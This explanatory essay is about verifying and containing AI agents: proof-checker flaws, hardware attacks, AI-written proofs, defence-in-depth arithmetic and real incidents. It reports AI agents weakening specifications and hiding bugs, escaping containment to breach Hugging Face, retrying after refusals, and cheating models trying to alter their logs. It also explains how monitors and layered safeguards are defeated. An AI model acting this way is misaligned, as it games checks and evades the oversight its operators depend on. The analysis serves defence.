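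Two security reports from 2026 describe different flaws in Lean. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, describes the flaw in the core checker behind Kumar's disproof. He warns that any safety certificate based on Lean would be unsupported until someone rechecked the proofs with a corrected version. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a flaw outside the core checker. For one operation on text, Lean's compiled code gave a different answer from Lean's logical definition, which made it possible to derive a contradiction.

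A careful reader could spot the Trail of Bits flaw because Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on, and the list for the fake proof of Fermat's theorem included an extra entry for the compiler. The list was empty for the flaw that Brossard describes, so a reader could not have spotted that one this way.

These weren't isolated cases. A week before the fix for the Collatz flaw, Lean (2026) had released a fix for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes for 10 August list several more, and OpenAI's internal models then found others. In some cases nanoda rejected the false proof and in others it didn't:

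| Fixed in the release of | Flaw in Lean | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | A missing check on one kind of definition | Yes in a week-old version, no in the current one |
| 21 August | Earlier comparisons could change the result of later ones | No |
| 21 August | A test could misjudge whether an expression was a logical statement | Yes |
| 21 August | The checker's own memory could become corrupted | No |

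De Moura argues that independent checking still works. Kumar's disproof relied on two unrelated bugs in two programs, and the one in nanoda had already been fixed, so anyone using current versions of both would have rejected it. Lean's developers had argued in June that disagreements between independent checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. The August record mostly supports them, but Lean's notes also describe a false proof that both checkers accepted. Two checkers are much better than one, but their errors aren't fully independent, and someone who wants a false proof accepted can search for inputs on which both fail.

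All these flaws required a deliberately constructed proof. Someone writing an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger one by accident, so existing proofs are probably sound. The risk is greater when an AI agent writes the proof and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts it. De Moura commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," which are the cores of the checkers. Some of the flaws also required hostile code running in the same process as the checker. A company that has an agent prove its own sandbox correct should therefore recheck the proof in a clean environment, with more than one up-to-date checker.

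Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz affair, notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof checkers besides Lean, including Isabelle, which seL4 and the Isolation Engine depend on. seL4's clean record is some evidence that none of those bugs affected its proofs.

### Failures beneath the proof

A proof about a program describes how the program behaves on a model of the computer. If the real hardware behaves differently, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer guarantees how the program will behave on the machine.

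Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in tightly packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows so rapidly that it changes bits in a neighbouring row, which may belong to another program. In 2015, researchers at Google used this effect to give an ordinary program full control of a Linux machine. A hypervisor's memory table H is stored in the same kind of chips and is equally vulnerable. If a changed bit makes an entry of H point to another guest's memory, the separation between guests fails even though the hypervisor's code is correct. seL4's model does not include such changes, and Heiser says that if someone can make the hardware misbehave this way, "all bets are off".

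Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, defeats even the small bounds check at the start of this section. To save time, a modern processor predicts from earlier results whether i < n and starts work on the likelier branch before the check finishes. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the work, but it may already have read memory outside the list. That read can change which data is in the cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can detect the change by measuring how long later reads take. This can leak secret data even though the function, as proved, never returns anything from outside the list.

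Operating systems and compilers now contain countermeasures against known forms of Spectre, which slow programs down somewhat. These countermeasures are hard to verify because the official description of a processor's instructions leaves out timing. The omission is deliberate, so that manufacturers can build faster chips without changing the description, but it means a proof based on the description can't rule out leaks through timing. Researchers are working on extending seL4 to prevent these leaks. In the meantime, an operator can avoid part of the problem by running an untrusted agent on its own physical machine, with nobody else's secrets in memory.

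The model can also be wrong about ordinary behaviour. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved properties of a kernel using the official model of RISC-V, an open processor design. They couldn't complete one part of the proof because of an error in the model, which let one core restore access to a piece of memory just after another core had withdrawn it. The model's developers agreed that this was an error.

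To check their model of the hardware, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor, and proved that the model allowed every result they saw. These checks are useful, but they only test the model on particular programs, so even the most thorough proof rests on empirical evidence about the hardware.

### Whether AI makes proofs cheap enough

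Most software has no formal proof of correctness because writing one took experts years. AI is now rapidly reducing the time needed. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, which AI had produced in 11 days. The models don't need special training to write proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that a general coding agent, free to choose how to write whole proofs, outperformed purpose-built systems.

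The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it by directing many Claude Code agents in parallel.

| | seL4, first proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | 11 person-years | 102 days |
| Several cores at once | Not covered | Covered |
| Boot code | Assumed correct | Covered |
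| Leaks between programs | Covered by a later proof, except through timing | Not covered |

Even if both researchers worked all 102 days, they spent less than seven person-months. The agents also found 11 bugs in xv6's code. Keeping the proof up to date is tedious because any change to the source code alters the machine code throughout, but the agents made it practical. After each change, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

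The xv6 result includes a sandbox. A user can run any program with certain system calls blocked, such as those that open or delete files, and the theorem implies that the program won't change any file except those it was given at the start. Containers are meant to provide roughly the same protection, but here a proof covers every program. After an untrusted program has run, the theorem guarantees nothing about what appears on the screen until the next restart, because the program could print a fake command prompt.

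The agents still needed expert direction, and the researchers' prompts were about three times as long as their paper. The agents were good at filling in proofs but poor at choosing the concepts to organise them. Several times, an agent spent days producing more lemmas without getting closer to the goal. Each time, the researchers found they hadn't fully understood the problem themselves, and started again with a more precise request.

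Verifying Linux in the same way is still a long way off, because Linux is more than 6,000 times as long as xv6. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, the proof would be about ten billion lines long, and under Heiser's square law it would be far longer.

One way to verify more programs is to prove less about each. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on 123 existing open-source libraries. Developers already test these libraries with fuzzers, through specially written entry points. Claude turned such tests into specifications and proved that the compiled programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled RISC-V and Linux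 environment. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that, while writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs the fuzzers had missed.

These theorems rule out the kind of flaw attackers exploit most, in code that many people depend on. They don't guarantee that a library gives the right answers, and they don't cover uses of it through other entry points.

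Containing an agent may not require verifying all of Linux. The agent can work in an ordinary, flawed Linux system, provided that a small verified layer underneath keeps it away from everything else. Verification of seL4 and the Isolation Engine still leaves out parts such as multiple cores and device handling, but covering them looks much more attainable than it did in 2024, now that AI can write the proofs.

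### Who checks the specification

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that when proofs become easy to produce, the specification becomes the hard part. In one case they discuss, Claude Opus 5.5 formalised part of Anthropic's software after a couple of short prompts and produced 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct, because a proof only checks the code against the model's interpretation of what it should do.

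An AI model that writes both the specification and the proof can make its task easier by weakening the specification. One of Claude's proofs for Moon and Varshney's agent framework was valid but useless because the rule it enforced applied to an empty list. Kaashoek and Zeldovich saw similar behaviour in a much larger project, where early on their agents sometimes weakened a function's specification to make its proof easier. When a bug in xv6 prevented one agent from completing a proof, the agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption that hid the bug.

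The most instructive case came near the end, with a theorem meant to prove that files survive a power failure. The theorem assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't show that anything written before the failure would survive. An agent had noted this assumption among many minor details in a design document, but the researchers hadn't read that far. They learned of it only when they asked an agent whether all the projects were finished.

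They guarded against such mistakes in two ways. They kept specifications and proofs in separate files, to make clear which files an agent should leave alone while working on a proof. They also relied on a single top-level theorem, which describes what a user can type and what may then appear on the screen. The thousands of intermediate specifications don't have to be right individually, because the checker rejects the top-level theorem if they don't fit together. People therefore have to read only that theorem's statement and its definitions, not the 1.6 million lines of proof.

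Someone still has to read one statement carefully. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends specific tests before anyone relies on Lean code from an AI. It notes that in many cases nobody has applied them systematically, including the roughly 45% of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers from October that came with Lean code. Those papers concern theorems that mathematicians had already stated precisely, whereas few companies have precisely stated what their agents must never do.

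Some checks on a specification can be formal. seL4's researchers proved that their specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, a proof that would have failed if the specification had let programs read each other's memory. The project also tests the specification by trying ordinary uses and comparing the results with what its developers intended. Neither method reveals a property that nobody thought to require. The xv6 theorem, for example, doesn't guarantee that one program can't learn another's data, and a company would need that guarantee to keep an agent away from its customer records.

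## What several layers achieve together

Every safeguard described so far can fail, including the verified ones. Companies therefore put several safeguards around the same agent, so that if one fails, others may still work. Security engineers call this defence in depth. How much it helps depends mostly on whether the layers fail together and on what people do after one fails.

### The arithmetic

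Suppose a harmful action has to get past three layers, each of which misses 1% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same attempt is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one breach is about 1%.

Now suppose that some faults defeat every layer at once, which engineers call common-cause failure. The beta-factor model, a standard tool in nuclear safety, assumes that a share β of each layer's failures comes from a common cause and that the rest are independent. If each of n layers has miss rate p, then

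P(all miss) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Suppose there are three layers, each layer fails on 1% of attempts (p), and 10% of those failures (β) have a common cause that defeats all three layers at once. The common cause then adds 0.001 to the probability of a breach, and independent failures add 0.0000007. The total is about one in a thousand per attempt, and over 10,000 attempts the chance of at least one breach is above 99.99%.

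| Layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The second layer makes a breach about nine times less likely, the third reduces the remaining risk by only 8%, and the fourth has almost no effect. An operator in this position would do better to look for the shared cause of the failures than to add another layer. Even if only one in 10,000 of each layer's failures had a common cause, the risk with three layers would be double what it would be if the layers failed independently.

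Nobody has published a β for the safeguards around AI agents, so the value of one tenth is only an illustration. The model also assumes that a common cause defeats every layer, whereas a real one might defeat only two of the three. It treats attempts as independent, but a shared software flaw is either present or absent, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time until someone fixes it.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any part, because some attacks are hard for all of them to catch. Suppose nine attacks in ten are obvious and the rest are subtle, and each of three layers misses 0.1% of the obvious attacks and 9.1% of the subtle ones. Each layer then misses 1% of attacks overall. Even if the layers err independently on any particular attack, all three miss about 75 attacks in a million, rather than the one in a million expected if every attack were equally hard to catch.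 An attacker who sends only subtle attacks gets past all three about once in 1,300 attempts.

The independence model can also underestimate how well layers work together when one is strong exactly where another is weak. Designers can aim for that, but they can't assume it just because the layers come from different companies.

### Programs written separately fail together

Redundancy works well against physical wear because two pumps rarely wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't automatically apply to software, where failures come from design mistakes. Even in machinery, a shared design fault can defeat redundancy. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode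 of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Knight and Leveson tested a popular idea of the time, having several teams write the same program separately and deciding the output by vote. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

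Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but they often failed on the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On some inputs, eight programs failed together. When Knight and Leveson asked the programmers which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

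Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misdescribing it. Other researchers have since replicated the basic result. The latest replication, by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in June 2026, used AI coding agents from five vendors in place of students. The agents wrote 23 versions in each of three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 passed the acceptance test.

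| Programmers | Shared failures predicted by independence | Shared failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs shared fewer failures than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust they still shared about 70 times as many as would be expected if failures were independent. The counts for the three languages are almost identical, which suggests that mostly the same inputs caused failures in all of them. If so, changing the vendor and the language did little to make the mistakes independent. All the programs were written from one specification, which may have caused some of the shared mistakes. According to Shape of Code, no known study has isolated the specification's effect.

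The errors in these experiments were accidental, and the inputs were random. An ordinary user of two such programs would rarely meet an input that defeats both, but an attacker would look for one and reuse it. The experiments therefore probably understate the problem for security. They also don't provide a β for layers that do different jobs, such as a hypervisor and a classifier, which have less opportunity to make the same mistake.

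A company can't easily establish by testing how rarely its layers all fail together. To claim with 95% confidence that this happens at most once in a million attempts, it would need about three million realistic attempts with no joint failure, and the result would cover only attacks like those it had tried. Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at very high levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

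### An agent can take the layers one at a time

Multiplying the miss rates assumes that a single attempt has to get past all three layers. Even when the layers are independent, an agent that keeps whatever it has gained can get past them one at a time. If each layer fails once in a hundred attempts, the agent needs about 100 attempts per layer, or 300 in total, instead of a million. If 100 agents work in parallel and share every success, they need about five rounds on average.

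OpenAI's agents behaved roughly like this when they shared what they had found on the package server. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the server's storage, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a hidden program running there, because they could create new credentials at any time.

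OpenAI now argues that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls, because an attacker must then get past all of them at the same time. That is true only if the defender undoes the attacker's progress. Giving each task a fresh environment, issuing new credentials and fixing each flaw quickly all help to do this. Rebuilding a machine does much less good if the agents' notes on how to break into it are still on a shared disk.

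Layers that look separate on a diagram often rely on the same part. For each layer i, let Tᵢ be its trusted computing base. Any single part that belongs to

T₁ ∩ T₂ ∩ T₃

can defeat all three layers if it fails in the wrong way. Common members include:

- **A kernel.** One kernel enforces all of a container's restrictions, and Firecracker relies on the host's kernel too.
- **A service.** OpenAI's package server, meant partly to limit its containers' contact with the outside, became the agents' way out.
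- **A credential.** Many of OpenAI's research workloads used one shared password for the package server. It was enough to build the message board without exploiting any flaw, and agents later turned it into administrator rights.
- **Trust in the user.** An attacker who fools the user can defeat training and classifiers together, as in Anthropic's February exercise.

Investigators can also become a shared weakness. After that exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in an internal chat channel to discuss it. Somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read the channel, so the staff added a distinctive string to the thread that would help them notice if an agent picked up its contents.

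### What different kinds of layer add

Two layers of the same kind tend to miss the same failures, so it helps to combine layers that do different jobs. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training, prompts and classifiers mainly reduce the likelihood. Hard controls can limit the damage, even after the other layers have failed.

Take the company whose agent pays invoices, and suppose it caps the daily total at $5,000. If R is the cap per day and T is the number of days before somebody stops the agent, then

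loss ≤ R × T.

If an accountant checks the payments every week, a fraudster can take at most $35,000. If nobody ever checks, the fraud can continue indefinitely and the loss has no limit. Even with weekly checks, the company still wants a model that reads the invoices and makes fraud less frequent.

Monitoring is the layer that shortens T. A long attack also gives a monitor many chances to catch it. If the monitor notices each harmful step half the time and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses every step of a 20-step attack is about one in a million. OpenAI replayed some of the runs from the Hugging Face incident through the reviewer model it uses in its coding product. In preliminary tests, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

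But some attacks leave nothing unusual in the logs. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned document has made an agent send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the agent reads them, even though this causes delay and still misses some attacks.

Hard controls can help here by producing better alarms. Harmless programs seldom try to do what a well-chosen rule forbids, so a refused action deserves attention. OpenAI is also adding tripwires, which are typically planted items, such as false credentials, that a harmless program has no reason to touch, so an alert from one needs little interpretation. A refusal that nobody reviews only prompts the agent to try another route, as one of OpenAI's agents did on 9 July.

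### Alerts that people didn't act on

Three barriers in front of an agent stop it if any one of them holds, but monitoring works only if a tool detects the activity, somebody understands it, and somebody then stops it in time. If each of these steps succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time.

OpenAI's record from the summer of 2026 is the most detailed public example.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
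|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported port scanning, in which a program tries many entry points on a network to see which ones respond | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 5 July | An outage led responders to find that agents had taken administrator control of the package server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
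| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual account activity in the research systems | Investigated, then stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Recognised the connection, told Hugging Face and blocked the test everywhere |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's tools had raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, and its staff had found a serious compromise six days before. The June responders had worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and to move across the network, but on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know about the board or see its significance. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected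 OpenAI's data.

Responders in June were looking at agents that OpenAI had told to hack as part of a test, where port scanning is normal, so it's easy to judge their response too harshly in hindsight. Any company that tests dangerous abilities will have the same difficulty, because the tests produce activity that looks much like real misuse.

OpenAI has since expanded the monitor that reads its models' reasoning and actions. It estimates that the current version would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate itself, after learning what the attack looked like. A day would probably have been enough if people had promptly decided to stop the agents, but the breach happened even though the people who got the June alert had two weeks to act.

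The new rules about what happens after a page may therefore matter more than the monitor. If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responded. Knight and Leveson describe an older example of stopping when in doubt. In Swedish railway signalling, two separately written programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between them turned the lights red without anyone first having to settle which program was right.

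The monitor also has to withstand tampering by the model. In the runs OpenAI examined, models that had cheated sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records so that the automatic grader wouldn't notice. None of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

A test published on 1 December 2026 gives some idea of how well layered defences work without people to back them up. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

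The network had many of the layers that security guides recommend. Its corporate, management and research sections had separate account systems. Administrators worked from a dedicated machine, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and software on the computers monitored them for signs of attack. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, this one contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

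Each agent started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its goal was to recover the stored form of the password for the research section's main administrator account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
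|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

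Several conditions made the attack easier, as Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- The models ran with their cyber safeguards off.
- The security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system responded to an attack.
- The institute had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well inside nested virtual machines.
- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
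- A mistake in the router's settings let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

The router mistake removed a layer that the designers thought they had, even though specialists had built this network with unusual care. A real company would have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacked, such as old equipment and employees who open malicious emails. But it might also have stronger cloud-based defences, which the test left out.

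The lack of defenders is probably the largest gap. When the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a weaker network in April, it cautioned that its test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). Zero Energy added automatic protection but still had no one to respond. A good security team might well catch an intruder that needs 15 hours, but OpenAI's experience in June and July is a reason not to count on it.

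So the test shows that a capable agent can get through a set of good preventive layers if it has time and nobody interferes, but it doesn't measure how often these models would defeat a defended company. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but even that is far above one in a million. An attacker could also repeat GPT-6.2 Astra's median run about 60 times for $10,000.

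The institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit, without human help, unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

### What the layers cost

False alarms add up across layers. If any of three layers can block an action, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions, together they block about 3% of them (1 − 0.99³). Making the layers more independent raises this rate, even though it lowers the rate of missed harmful actions. An agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would hit about 30 false blocks, and its users would soon ask for exceptions.

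Some layers also weaken others. Claude Cowork's virtual machine, for example, hides the agent's activity from the customer's security software. Suppose that an agent escapes from a light sandbox in 1% of sessions and that monitoring catches 90% of those escapes, so undetected escapes occur in 0.1% of sessions. A stricter sandbox halves the escapes, but if it also cuts detection to 50%, undetected escapes rise to 0.25% of sessions. These figures are invented, and a good hypervisor should do much better than halve the escapes, but the operator still has to account for its effect on detection as well as on escapes.

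Putting a sensor inside the virtual machine restores some visibility into what happens there, but an agent that becomes root may be able to switch it off. A sensor outside is safer but detects less, mostly network traffic and file changes. It is probably best to use both and raise an alarm if the inner one stops reporting.

Operators also tend to loosen other safeguards when they add a new layer. Anthropic says a tight boundary lets people relax their oversight, and it offers a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run unattended, without approval for each action. This may be reasonable, since tired users approve nearly everything anyway. But a company that adds a sandbox and then drops the approvals has replaced one layer with another, so its risk calculation shouldn't count both.

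Companies also loosen restrictions over time because broader access makes AI systems more useful. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. By then such access had become routine and had made its developers more productive. OpenAI varied the rules for the research containers by workload because some tasks needed web pages or software packages. OpenAI says it balanced security against utility based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Its agents had been writing files to the package server since April.
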